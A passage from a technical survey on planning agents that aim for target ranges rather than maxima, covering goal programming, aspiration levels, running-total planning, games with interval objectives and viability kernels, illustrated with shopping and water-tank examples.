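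Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their agent runs while learning satisfies the limits. Within those limits, the agent still maximises a combination of objectives. The guarantee requires that the agent knows from the start a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and the values of the limited quantities under that policy. If it knows neither, it may violate the limits early on, but the total violation stays below a constant however long it learns. Because the method needs room to spare, it can only work with a range, not a single target value. For example, a policy that averages 4 apples meets the limits "at least 3" and "at most 5" with room to spare, but no policy can do that when the goal is exactly 4.

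## When targets conflict or cannot be reached

The planning procedures described so far start from a target that some policy can meet, but sometimes no policy can. On the original shopping trip, the agent can average at most six apples, so no policy can meet a household's target of eight to nine. When there are several quantities, each target may be feasible alone but not together with the others, as with nine apples and nine oranges over the two market days.

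### Refusing, or moving to the nearest feasible point

The planner can detect the problem before it acts by comparing the target with the feasible range or region, then reject the task and tell the household why. This is the cautious choice if someone is available to revise the target and inaction does no harm. But refusing can leave the household further from its target. If the agent can buy only six of the eight apples needed, refusing to shop leaves the household with none.

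Alternatively, the planner can move the target to the nearest feasible point, as the procedures already do for single actions. If the target is eight to nine apples, the nearest feasible point is an average of six. Only the maximising policy, walking and buying six, achieves this.

If only part of a target range is feasible, sliding the whole range into the feasible range can make the planner aim outside the target. Suppose the household asks for 5 to 8 apples, but at most 6 are feasible. Sliding the range, as Heitzig's procedure does for each action, gives 3 to 6, so the planner aims for the midpoint of 4.5, which is less than the household asked for. Cutting off the infeasible part instead leaves 5 to 6, with a midpoint of 5.5.

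When there are targets for several metrics, such as the number of apples and the number of oranges, the nearest feasible point depends on how much a missing apple counts compared with a missing orange. Goal programming requires the designer to state this weighting.

### Goal programming

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, date the method to about 1952 and its name to about ten years later. For each quantity with a target g, the planner introduces two variables that can't be negative, n for the shortfall and p for the overshoot:

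quantity + n − p = g

Goal programming then minimises a weighted sum of the shortfalls and overshoots. If the target is six apples and the plan provides four, the shortfall n is 2 and the overshoot p is 0. The equation quantity + n − p = g would also allow n = 3 and p = 1, but with positive weights this gives a larger sum, so minimising rules it out. The two variables replace the distance |quantity − g|, which has a kink at the target, with linear terms that can be used in an ordinary linear programme.

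The interval version gives each quantity a range. Charnes and Collomb applied it to economic stabilisation policy in 1972. The penalty is flat inside the range, usually at zero, and rises outside it, possibly more steeply on one side than on the other. Charnes and Cooper show that any penalty made of straight segments is a weighted sum of distances to the points where the segments meet, plus a linear term. For a range of six to eight apples and a penalty of 1 for each apple too few or too many, the formula is

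penalty = ½|a − 6| + ½|a − 8| − 1.

For a target range of six to eight apples, the penalty can be half the distance to six plus half the distance to eight, minus one. Five apples then get a penalty of ½ + 1½ − 1 = 1, and seven get ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. Linear programming therefore works for ranges too, as long as each further step outside the range adds at least as much penalty as the step before. If a later missing apple added less penalty than the first, one of the distances would have a negative weight, and increasing its shortfall n and excess p together would lower the total penalty without limit.

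### A bag too small for both goals

Suppose the agent's bag holds twelve apples, and a melon takes up as much room as three apples. The household wants an average of six to eight apples and three to four melons. Even the lower limits need room for 15 apples. Let a and m be the average numbers of apples and melons, let n be the shortfall below each range and p the excess above it, and let u and v be the penalties for each missing or surplus piece. The linear programme is:

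minimise uₐnₐ + vₐpₐ + uₘnₘ + vₘpₘ

subject to

a + nₐ ≥ 6 and a − pₐ ≤ 8

m + nₘ ≥ 3 and m − pₘ ≤ 4

a + 3m ≤ 12

all variables ≥ 0

The size of the bag is a hard limit, while the targets can give way at a price.

First, suppose the household gives a missing melon a weight of 2 and a missing apple a weight of 1. A bag with six apples and two melons is full and lacks one melon, for a penalty of 2. To fit another melon, the agent would have to take out three apples, which would raise the penalty to 3. Taking out a melon would only make room for apples the household doesn't need. The best plan is therefore six apples and two melons.

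Now suppose the household gives melons strict priority. The planner first minimises the shortfall in melons, which three melons reduce to zero. It then minimises the shortfall in apples while keeping the melon shortfall at zero. Three melons leave room for three apples, so the best plan is three of each.

The two answers differ, even though the weights also favoured melons, because a melon counted only twice as much as an apple but took up three times the room. If the household raises the melon's weight above 3, the weighted plan also becomes three of each.

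Charnes and Cooper define a strict priority as a weight so large that no multiple of a lower-priority weight can match it. The planner then accepts any loss on the second goal for the slightest gain on the first. If the household raised its lower limit to four melons, an agent with strict priorities would bring home four melons and no apples, while the weighted plan would still be six apples and two melons.

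A third rule minimises the largest weighted miss instead of the sum. With the original targets and the same weights of 2 and 1, the results are:

| Rule | Apples | Melons |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weighted sum of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Strict priority for melons | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest largest weighted miss | 4.8 | 2.4 |

In the last row, both weighted misses are 1.2, so the agent can't reduce one without increasing the other. The planner can pass these averages to the step-by-step procedure as a target point.

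All three plans fill the bag on every trip, because that is the only way to average a full bag. The answers would be the same if the ranges had no upper limits and the household had asked for "at least six apples and at least three melons". When both quantities are below their ranges, minimising 2nₘ + nₐ is the same as maximising 2m + a. So when the household asks for too much, an agent that minimises its miss loses most of the latitude that a range was supposed to give it.

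Priorities can also make a plan unstable. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, point out that an arbitrarily small change in a weight can change the result completely. Suppose apples and melons share the top priority with weights of 1 and 3, and the second priority is low cost. All full bags between six apples with two melons and three of each tie on the top priority, so cost decides between them. If the melon's weight is 3.01 instead, only three of each is optimal and cost no longer matters.

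### Weights and ranges in practice

Giving goals equal weights does not divide a shortage equally between them. Charnes and Cooper solve an example from a manpower model for the US Navy. In the first period, the goals are 30 workers of one type and 200 of another. Each worker of the first type counts 15 towards a limit of 3,000, and each of the second type counts 13, so meeting both goals would take 3,050. With equal weights, the best plan has all 200 workers of the second type and about 27 of the first. The whole shortage falls on the first type because leaving out one of those workers frees 15 of the limit, rather than 13.

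In the second period, the goals are 70 workers of the first type and 300 of the second, which together require 4,950 against a limit of 4,000. The first type falls to 44, the minimum that the model allows, before the second type falls to about 257. Without that minimum, the first type would have fallen by 63 workers before the second type fell. A designer who wants to spread a shortage across goals has to set such minimums, choose different weights or minimise the largest miss.

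Charnes and Cooper also describe how the US Coast Guard's marine environmental protection programme set a target range of 20 to 40 per cent for the share of oil transfers between vessels and shore that the Coast Guard monitored. The penalty curve partly reflected an assumed relationship between monitoring and oil spills, and how confident the programme's managers were in that relationship at different levels of monitoring. It also reflected the managers' own preferences. The penalty inside the range wasn't zero, and the managers could adjust its level and slopes in view of competing programmes.

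This curve reflects both what the managers would accept and what they didn't know. If better data had shown that spills fell sharply between 20 and 30 per cent, the flat stretch would not have been justified, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

### Aspiration and reservation levels

Weights are hard to choose because people rarely know how many apples a melon is worth to them. Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, uses aspiration levels instead. In his idealised organisation, a boss states a level for each quantity and the staff work out a plan. The boss and staff agree on whether more or less of each quantity is better, but not necessarily on how to trade one for another. If the staff can't reach the levels, they come as close as they can. If they can reach the levels but not exceed them, they match them exactly. If they can do better, they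 decide how to use the surplus. The boss then accepts the plan or changes the levels. In this reference point method, a computer takes the place of the staff.

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support*, give each quantity a reservation level as well, the least that the user will accept. The score of a quantity is 0 at its reservation level and 1 at its aspiration level. Ogryczak and Lahoda describe a simple version from a system for planning shipments and the location of facilities. With r for the reservation level, g for the aspiration level and q for a quantity of which more is better, it amounts to

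σ = γ(q − r)/(g − r) if q is below r

σ = (q − r)/(g − r) if q is between r and g

σ = 1 + β(q − g)/(g − r) if q is above g

Here γ is greater than 1, so falling below the reservation level costs extra, and β is between 0 and 1, so a surplus above the aspiration level earns only a small bonus. With k quantities and a very small positive number ε, the planner maximises

smallest σ + (ε/k) × sum of all σ.

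The first term looks after the quantity that is doing worst, and the second decides between plans that tie on it.

In the bag example, suppose the aspiration levels are six apples and three melons, and the reservation levels are three apples and one melon. The best plan averages five apples and 2⅓ melons, which gives both quantities a score of 2/3. The small second term doesn't change this. If the household decides that it needs at least two melons, the reservation level for melons rises to two. The best plan then averages 4.5 apples and 2.5 melons, and both scores fall to 1/2. A unit of a quantity counts for more when its two levels are closer together, so the levels determine the weights.

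As Lewandowski and Wierzbicki point out, the user can also learn what is feasible from the best achievable score. If it is between 0 and 1, some plan meets all the reservation levels but none meets all the aspiration levels. If the household insists on at least five apples and 2.5 melons, the best score is negative, because these would need room for 12.5 apples. A designer could have the agent compromise when the best score is at least 0 and refuse the task when it is negative. This would be better than setting a single target for each quantity, because the agent couldn't then distinguish a disappointing plan from an unacceptable one.

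### Acceptable plans that are worse than others

A serious objection to goal programming, from specialists in multi-criteria optimisation, is that a plan can match every target and still be worse on every quantity than another available plan. They call a plan dominated if another is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one.

Goal programming can choose a dominated plan even when a target is out of reach. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two quantities, both better when lower, which can be read as days until delivery and cost in euros. The best available trade-offs run from one day for two euros to two days for one euro, and the targets are zero days and three euros. Goal programming may then choose one day for three euros over one day for two euros. Both plans miss the delivery target by a day, but the more expensive one hits the cost target exactly, while the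 cheaper one comes in a euro below it, which goal programming counts as a miss. If the designer gives savings a weight of zero, the two plans only tie.

Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, traces the fault to measuring plans by their distance from a target. This distance falls as a quantity approaches the target and rises after the quantity passes it, even if going further is an improvement. In 1976, Milan Zeleny proposed setting targets far beyond anything feasible, so that no plan can overshoot them. Wierzbicki objects that this removes the method's appeal, since people like to set goals they might reach.

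The standard repair is a second optimisation step. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, describes a version that first minimises the weighted sum of the amounts by which outcomes miss their targets, then maximises the weighted sum of the amounts by which they beat them, without increasing the first sum. In the delivery example, the first step gives one day and allows any cost from two to three euros, and the second step selects two euros.

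The final plan can't be dominated if all weights are positive. Suppose another plan were better on one quantity and no worse on the rest. It would either have a smaller total miss, which contradicts the first step, or the same miss and a larger surplus, which contradicts the second.

The score with aspiration and reservation levels makes a similar repair in a single formula, because β rewards a plan for going beyond the aspiration level. In goal programming, this is a negative weight on the surplus, which Ogryczak and Lahoda call a crucial change in the method's philosophy. The two repairs can lead to different plans. In Ogryczak's example, one plan misses one of three targets by one unit and meets the other two exactly, while a second plan misses two targets by one unit each and exceeds the third by ten. The single formula can rank the second plan higher, depending on its weights, but the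 repair that uses two separate steps never ranks it higher.

### When neither more nor less is better

Both repairs require every quantity to have a direction that counts as better. For quantities where more is better, Ogryczak formally assumes that increasing any one of them while the others stay the same always improves the outcome. This contradicts the assumption in classical goal programming that no outcome is better than the target. Under Ogryczak's assumption, an outcome with one more apple than the target, and otherwise the same, would be better than the target.

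Giving up the second assumption does no harm for costs and delivery times, since a household that budgets ten euros is happy to spend eight. But it matters for a two-sided range. Suppose the household wants two to three apples and the planner applies the repair as if more were better. All averages of at least 2 pass the first step, and in the second step the agent walks and buys six. If the designer keeps the upper limit of 3 as a constraint, the agent walks and buys three every time. Three is acceptable, but the agent is now getting as many apples as possible up to a cap. *A new achievement scalarizing function based on parameterization in multiobjective optimization* (2012) describes how such scores minimise the distance from an unattainable reference point and maximise the distance from an attainable one. A designer who chose a range to avoid maximisation would therefore reintroduce it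 by using such a score.

However, the objection also holds only if having more of a quantity, or less of it, is better. If the household doesn't care whether it gets two apples or three, neither plan is worse as far as apples are concerned. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki mention a mathematical counterpart. If the set of changes that count as improvements has no interior, every attainable outcome is weakly efficient, meaning that no other attainable outcome is strictly better on all counts. A quantity for which neither more nor less is better produces such a set.

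When a plan falls outside a range, moving closer to it is still better. We can therefore call a plan dominated if another plan is at least as close to every range and closer to at least one. Minimising a weighted sum of misses never selects a dominated plan if all the weights are positive, but minimising the largest miss can. Suppose the household with the small bag also wants one or two lemons, which the agent can carry in a pocket. The apples and melons already make the largest weighted miss 1.2, so the agent could bring three lemons without increasing it. A second step that minimises the sum of the misses would correct this without assuming that more lemons, or fewer, are better.

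Many tasks combine a target range with a quantity to be minimised. For example, a household may want six to eight apples for as little money as possible. The designer can have the agent use only cost to choose among plans that meet the target, so that it has no reason to favour either end of the range unless that saves money. But fewer apples usually cost less, so the agent will tend to buy six. To keep the whole range open, the designer can have the agent first choose a number of apples and then look for a cheap way to buy them. Strictly minimising the cost still carries the same risk as strictly minimising any other selection criterion, since the cheapest apples may be rotten.

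## Requiring the actual result to fall in the range

A household that needs one apple for a lunchbox gains little from a plan that buys one apple on average. In the earlier example, the agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days. Under the version of the expected-value procedure that Heitzig, Dima and Fischer rejected, it ends up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A planner that remembers how many apples it has already bought always ends up with exactly one, because it buys on one day and skips the other.

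The version they adopted also gets exactly one apple here, but only because every purchase succeeds. Suppose instead that the stall has a 1/2 chance of being sold out on the first day. If the agent tries to buy on that day, its expected total can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on what it does on the second day. The target of 1 is halfway up this range, so the agent sets its target for the second day halfway up that day's range, at 0.5, whether or not it got an apple. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to buy. The probabilities of getting zero, one and two apples are again 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the agent took account of the apples it already had, it could still get exactly one every time.

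### Planning with a running total

The general remedy is to make the running total part of the state. Let W(s, c) be the highest probability with which any policy can end in the target range, starting from state s with a total of c so far. In a terminal state, W is 1 if c is in the range and 0 if it isn't. For all other states, the planner works backwards:

W(s, a, c) = average over s′ of W(s′, c + δ(s, a, s′))

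W(s, c) = the largest W(s, a, c) among the available actions

In the example with the unreliable stall, an agent with no apple on the second day can guarantee success by buying one, and an agent with one apple can guarantee it by buying nothing. W is therefore 1 on the second day in both cases, and it is also 1 at the start.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) uses this recursion for non-negative whole-number costs. It also allows any combination of limits, such as "at most 1, or between 5 and 6". Gaps between the allowed ranges cause trouble when the goal concerns averages, but not here, because the planner only checks each final total against the set.

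The agent also no longer needs to randomise. W is a maximum over actions, so some single action always achieves it, whereas averaging 2.5 apples on the shopping trip required a mixture of actions.

Remembering the total helps even when the goal has only an upper limit. In an example adapted from Haase and Kiefer, a traveller has five euros for a journey of two legs. The first leg costs one or three euros with equal probability. For the second, the traveller can take a bus for three euros or a taxi that costs one or six euros with equal probability. The best plan is to take the bus after a cheap first leg, for a total of four euros, and the taxi after an expensive one, for a total of four or nine. This plan stays within budget with probability 3/4, while always taking the bus or always taking the taxi does so only half the time. The best plan also costs more on average, 5.25 euros against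 5 for always taking the bus, so an agent that minimised its average cost would go over budget more often.

A household may accept a 95 per cent chance of an acceptable result. The planner can then treat the probability of success as a metric and use the earlier procedures to keep it between 0.95 and 1. But Heitzig's procedure would aim for the midpoint and succeed with probability exactly 0.975, even when the agent could be certain of success. On the shopping trip, it might stay at home one week in 40 just to lower the probability to that level. The version by Dima and colleagues, which makes a preferred action as likely as possible, can avoid this if the designer has it prefer actions that are sure to succeed.

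### How the model grows

Adding the running total can make a model much larger. In the earlier example of an agent that harvests or eats up to six apples a day for a week, the original model needs only eight states, one for each day and one for the end. The total can be anything from −6 to 6 after one day and from −42 to 42 after seven, so the larger model needs 344 states, one for each combination of day and total. Tracking a second quantity of the same kind raises the number to 20,840.

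These numbers are still small for a computer. The serious problem arises when the metric can take many different values. Suppose an agent makes 30 decisions. The first either adds 1 to the total or leaves it alone, the second either adds 2 or leaves it alone, and the amount keeps doubling. The agent can end with any of more than a billion totals, although the whole task fits on one page. Haase and Kiefer point out that when costs can't be negative, a planner can treat all totals above the largest limit in the goal as the same. The work is then polynomial in that limit. But adding one digit to the limit can make it ten times larger, so the work can still grow exponentially with the length of the task description.

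Haase and Kiefer prove that a much faster general method is unlikely. For models without cycles, such as those of Dima and colleagues, deciding whether some policy keeps the total within given limits with a given probability is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. If the model may contain cycles, the problem is complete for exponential time, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Even checking the probability under a fixed plan is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class that contains subset sum. By contrast, the planner can calculate the range of feasible *averages* in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

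Part of their proof uses a game based on subset sum. The agent decides whether to include the first number, a coin toss decides whether to include the second, and they continue to alternate. The agent wants the included numbers to sum to T. To be certain of success, it must be able to reach T whatever the coin tosses are, just as it would if an opponent who wanted it to fail chose their results.

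Even a single upper limit can make the agent aim for an exact total, although lower costs are always better. In a model by Haase and Kiefer, each payment gives the agent a small chance of finishing at once, in proportion to the amount paid, and an agent that never finishes this way ends up over budget. The agent therefore does best to spend as close to the limit as possible without exceeding it. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem with a single limit in a model with cycles is as hard as it is with combinations of limits.

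These are worst cases, and they require numbers with many digits. A household that counts apples won't run into them. With prices, rounding can help if the goal is a range, because a range leaves room for rounding error and an exact target such as 25 euros doesn't. If the planner rounds each change to the nearest ten cents, the running total is off by at most five cents per step, or 2.50 euros after 50 steps. To end between 20 and 30 euros, it can aim for a rounded total between 22.50 and 27.50. Any plan that achieves this in the rounded model will also keep the actual total between 20 and 30 euros.

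### Counting how far a result misses

If the target range is two to three apples, an agent that maximises the probability of success treats four apples and forty as equally bad. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can account for the size of the miss. The method works backwards through the model and stores, for each state, the whole probability distribution of future totals instead of a single average. It also adds a number called the stock to the state.

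Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus everything the agent has collected so far. An agent that has to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. The designer can therefore give the same agent a different target by changing the starting value, instead of training a new agent.

With discounting, where a reward counts for less the later it comes, the stock changes according to

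new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the agent starts at −1. If it collects nothing in the first step, its stock falls to −2, because a reward in the next step counts only half and the agent now needs 2 to make up the difference. The stock always shows the agent what it still lacks, measured in rewards at their present value.

For a range from g₁ to g₂, Ávila Pires and colleagues use two copies of the total and two stocks, which start at −g₁ and −g₂. If τ is the total, the score to maximise is the average of

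min(τ − g₁, 0) − max(τ − g₂, 0).

This score is 0 if the result is in the range and falls by 1 for each unit outside it. With a range of two to three apples, a trip that ends with none scores −2, one that ends with three scores 0 and one that ends with six scores −3. The score has the same shape as the interval penalties in goal programming, but it applies to the result of each run rather than to the average. Its average is 0 only if the result is certain to be in the range. A designer can add up such scores for several quantities, with a separate stock for each limit.

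When no plan is certain to succeed, this score and the probability of success can favour different plans. Suppose the market sells only bags of four apples and closed boxes, and a box contains three apples nine times in ten and 23 otherwise. The household again wants two or three. The score favours the bag, because a bag always misses by one apple and a box misses by two on average. Maximising the probability of success favours the box, which is acceptable 90 per cent of the time, whereas a bag never is. Neither is the right choice for every household, so the designer has to know how much worse a large miss is than a small one.

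The method finds the best policy for a score only if the score meets two conditions. First, if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain at least as good when the starting point is random. Second, the ranking of plans must stay the same when all totals are multiplied by the factor γ. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if either condition is missing, choosing the best-looking action at each step can fail. For discounted tasks with no fixed end, their proof also requires Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the distribution of totals changes the score by at most a proportionate amount. The range score meets all three conditions.

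A score of 1 for success and 0 for failure doesn't meet the third condition, because it jumps at the edge of the range. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait until the next day and choose again. It scores 1 if its discounted total is above zero. Collecting tomorrow scores as well as collecting today, so the agent can always wait one more day without lowering the score it can still get. But if it keeps waiting forever, it never collects the reward and scores 0. A deadline solves this problem. It is an open question whether every score that doesn't meet the third condition can fail in a similar way.

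They also show that an ordinary reward can express the range once the stock is part of the state. The reward for each step is the change in the score. For a range of two to three, the first two apples give a reward of 1 each, the third gives 0 and every further apple gives −1. An ordinary maximising planner can then pursue this particular goal without distributions, but it needs to know the stock to tell the second apple from the fourth.

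Ávila Pires and colleagues tested a learning version, called DηN, in small gridworlds and in the video game Pong. In one gridworld, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. When they asked for discounted totals of 7, 5 and 3, it averaged 6.95, 4.98 and 3.00 over 30 training runs. Its worst average miss was 0.15. Discounting makes some totals impossible to hit exactly, so they also asked the agent for totals it had already produced. It missed those by at most about 0.03. In another gridworld, with a discount factor of 1/2, it reached the requested totals by choosing when to collect a reward.

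Pong was harder. The agent had to finish with a given discounted difference between its points and its opponent's, which sometimes meant letting the opponent score. It averaged 1.90 when asked for 2 and −3.97 when asked for −4, but only 2.26 when asked for 4, probably because its training included too few games with such high totals. The researchers had to shorten the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because a point scored 25 seconds into a game changes the discounted total by only about 0.32. They also had to replay recorded moves with different stocks so that the agent could learn about many targets from a single point, and they couldn't reproduce the results without doing this.

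None of these experiments used a range with two limits. The closest one required the agent to collect at least a certain amount as quickly as possible. With a minimum of 1, it collected 1.41 on average and took about 11.6 steps, although an ideal agent would have needed at most eight. When the researchers made the penalty for a shortfall ten times larger, the agent fell short less often but collected 3.38. They suspect that the larger penalty magnified small errors in its estimates. An upper limit would also penalise the excess, but such errors could then make it hard for the agent to stay within the range.

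### An opponent who pushes the total out of the range

Sometimes the total depends on an opponent who wants the agent to fail. If the task has a fixed end, the running-total method needs only one change. Wherever the opponent chooses, the planner takes the smallest W among the possible next states instead of the average. A planner that must succeed in every possible run can treat chance the same way.

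A small example shows why a range requires more of the agent than a minimum. The opponent puts one or two apples in a bag, and then the agent adds one or two. If the goal is at least three apples, the agent can always add two, whatever the opponent did. If the goal is exactly three, or anything between 2.5 and 3.5, the agent has to remember how many apples the opponent put in, and add two if he put in one or one if he put in two.

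Hunter and Raskin (2014), in *Quantitative games with interval objectives*, study this difference in games that never end. A player and an opponent move a token between positions on a graph, and each move adds a number to a sequence. The player wins if a payoff calculated from the sequence falls in an acceptable range, or in one of several. When the goal is only to reach a threshold, both sides can play perfectly without memory for all the payoffs below. For a range, the player needs the following:

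| Payoff | Memory for one range | Memory for several ranges | How hard it is to decide who wins with one range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number that keeps recurring | None | None | Polynomial time |
| Long-run average | Finite | Infinite | In both NP and coNP |
| Discounted sum, range with some width | Finite | Finite, if the gaps have width too | PSPACE-complete |
| Discounted sum, exact value | Infinite | Infinite | At least as hard as PSPACE; perhaps impossible |
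| Total | Finite | Infinite | At least as hard as exponential time |

Problems in both NP and coNP have short proofs for "yes" and for "no" answers. Threshold games for the last three kinds of payoff (average, discounted sum and total) are also in both classes. Using a single range instead of a threshold therefore makes the decision harder for discounted sums and totals but, as far as anyone knows, not for averages.

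The reason is that, for a long-run average, the player can handle the two limits separately. A planner first removes all positions from which the opponent can force the average below the lower limit, then those from which the opponent can force it above the upper limit. Removing positions may leave the player with fewer safe moves elsewhere, so the planner repeats both steps until neither removes any more. From the remaining positions, the player has one memoryless strategy that keeps the average from falling below the lower limit and another that keeps it from rising above the upper one. The player uses the first while the running average is low and the second while it is high. Each switch can move the total off target by only a limited amount, which affects the average less and less as the game goes on.

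Tracking the exact average would take unlimited memory. In Hunter and Raskin's method, the player instead ignores every loop whose own average lies in the range and adds up only the others. That sum stays within fixed bounds, so the player needs only finite memory.

An early excess doesn't lose its effect on a total in this way. Hunter and Raskin use countdown games to show how hard games with totals can be. In a countdown game, two players take turns to subtract numbers from a counter, and one of them wants it to hit exactly zero. Haase and Kiefer use the same games to prove their result for models with cycles. With a single range for the total, the opponent may need more memory than the player. For example, if the player wants a total of exactly zero, the opponent may have to know whether the current total is positive or negative, however large it has become.

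### Why two ranges can take infinite memory

The table shows that an agent may need infinite memory when there are several acceptable ranges for an average. In Hunter and Raskin's example, the acceptable set is (0, 1] ∪ [2, ∞), so the average must be either above 0 and at most 1, or at least 2.

We can think of the numbers as apples. Each day the opponent keeps the token brings two apples, and each day the player keeps it brings none. Passing the token over and back takes two days and brings two apples in all. Either side may keep the token as long as it likes.

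The player can win by counting. If the opponent keeps the token for 50 days, the player then keeps it for 50 days as well. Each full round then averages exactly one apple a day. If the opponent never passes it back, the average is two, which is also acceptable. (The running average may keep rising and falling, so Hunter and Raskin define the long-run average as the lowest level to which it keeps returning.)

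Now suppose the player's memory has only ten states. The opponent keeps the token for 11 days every time. The player must then pass it back within ten days or not at all, because after that its memory has returned to an earlier state and its behaviour repeats. If it never passes the token back, the average falls to zero. If it does, each round brings 24 apples in 13 to 23 days, so the average is between about 1.04 and 1.85, which is in the gap. If the player has a larger memory, the opponent just has to keep the token longer.

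If the household also accepted averages between 1 and 2, the player could pass the token back at once and wouldn't need to count. The difficulty comes from the gap between the accepted ranges. A designer who gives an agent two separate ranges for a long-run average may therefore be asking for a strategy that is easy to describe but that no finite machine can carry out.

### Hitting a discounted total exactly

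For discounted sums, the width of the range makes all the difference. Let W now be the largest number that a single move can add or subtract, and λ the discount factor. After n moves, the rest of the game can produce totals that differ by at most

2Wλⁿ / (1 − λ).

Once the gap between the highest and lowest totals still possible is smaller than the width of the range, those totals can't extend past both limits. The player then has only one limit to worry about, so it can maximize or minimize the total for the rest of the game. With changes of up to six apples a day and a discount factor of 0.9, this happens after 46 days for a range one apple wide, and after 68 days for a range a tenth as wide. The planner therefore has to search only a limited number of days ahead.

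If the range is a single value, its width is zero and this point never comes. Hunter and Raskin therefore left open whether any algorithm can decide in every case if the player can force an exact discounted total. The question is open even without an opponent. In the version defined in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025), an agent chooses one of two numbers at every step, and the problem is to decide whether some sequence of choices has a discounted sum of exactly t. The paper credits the question to Raskin and connects it with many other open problems.

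Suppose an agent can take one apple or none each day, the discount factor is 1/2, and the target is a discounted total of 4/3. The agent takes an apple on the first day and still needs 1/3, which is worth 2/3 when measured from the second day. It takes nothing on the second day, so on the third day it needs 4/3 again. It can therefore reach the target exactly by taking an apple every other day forever.

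With a discount factor of 2/5, the amount still lacking grows by a factor of 5/2 from one day to the next. If the target is 1/2, the denominator of that amount doubles every day, so no amount ever repeats. The search still ends, because after 12 days the agent lacks about 0.79, which is too little for another apple but more than the 2/3 it could collect by waiting a day. The target is therefore impossible. But if the search never reached such a dead end for some other target, it could go on for ever without confirming that a solution exists.

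If the discount factor is 1/2, 1/3 or any other fraction of the form 1/n, the denominators can't grow in this way. Hunter and Raskin report that earlier work solved the problem for these factors when there is no opponent. The general question is still open, according to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), which solves a counterpart that involves chance.

A designer can avoid the question by accepting a small error. With changes of up to six apples a day and a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that is allowed to miss the target by up to 0.01 in either direction has to look only 83 days ahead.

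## Keeping a quantity within a band over time

When a quantity must stay within a range at every moment, failure can become unavoidable while the quantity is still in the range. The household from the earlier example eats three apples a day, shops once a week and must always have between 5 and 26 apples. If it has ten the day after shopping, it is within the range, but two days later it will have only four, with the next trip still days away, and it can do nothing to prevent this. So a planner has to know which acceptable states lead to unacceptable ones whatever it does.

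### States from which the agent can hold the band

The viability kernel of a band is the set of all states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the band forever. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) credits the concept to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. Control engineers work with controlled invariant sets, in which the agent always has an action that keeps the system in the set. A band can contain many such sets, and the paper notes that the kernel is their union and therefore the largest of them.

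In a finite model, the planner finds the kernel by elimination. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes the procedure in terms of pairs of states and actions:

1. Start with all states in the band and all their actions.
2. Remove every action that leads to a state no longer on the list.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a water tank must always hold between 10 and 14 litres. Its net inflow is a whole number from −3 to 3 litres per minute. The valve turns slowly, so the controller can change the net inflow by at most 1 each minute. The level then changes by the new net inflow. With five whole-litre levels and seven net inflows, the band contains 35 states.

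The first round removes six of them. For example, if the tank holds 14 litres and the net inflow is 2, the controller can lower the inflow only to 1, so the tank rises to 15. The second round removes two more. A tank with 12 litres and an inflow of 3 can reach 14 litres with an inflow of 2, but the first round removed that state. The third round removes none, so the kernel has 27 states.

Now suppose that rain or a leak can also add or take away a litre each minute, after the controller has moved the valve. The planner then keeps an action only if every possible next state is still on the list, and the kernel shrinks to 17 states:

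| Net inflow | Safe levels, no disturbance | Safe levels, up to 1 litre of disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 13, 14 | none |
| −2 | 11 to 14 | 13, 14 |
| −1 | 10 to 14 | 11 to 14 |
| 0 | 10 to 14 | 10 to 14 |
| 1 | 10 to 14 | 10 to 13 |
| 2 | 10 to 13 | 10, 11 |
| 3 | 10, 11 | none |

The procedure also shows how much freedom the agent has. With 12 litres, no inflow and no disturbance, all three valve movements are safe, and the designer can use any criterion to choose among them. With 14 litres and an inflow of 1, the only safe action is to lower the inflow. The agent's state has to include the inflow as well as the level, but the agent doesn't need to randomise or keep a running total.

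If the household with the tank narrows the band to 10 to 12 litres, the disturbance makes the goal impossible. Three rounds remove all the states, and the longest the controller can be sure of staying in the band is two minutes, starting from 11 litres. *The method of characteristics revisited* proves a similar result for systems that follow a differential equation. If the system cannot stay in a closed and bounded region forever from any starting state, there is a longest possible stay, and some starting states achieve it. A planner given an impossible band could therefore try to stay in it as long as possible, or report the time limit to whoever set the band.

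If a model has finitely many states, the elimination always finishes, because there are only finitely many states to remove. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) relies on this by covering a bounded region with a finite grid. When the quantity is continuous, the procedure may never finish. Suppose a room's deviation from its ideal temperature doubles every hour, the air conditioning can then correct it by up to 1 degree, and the band extends 10 degrees either side of the ideal. After one round, the limit on the deviation is 5.5 degrees, because 2 × 5.5 − 1 = 10. The next rounds give 3.25, 2.125 and about 1.56. The limit approaches 1 degree, the boundary of the true kernel, but never reaches it.

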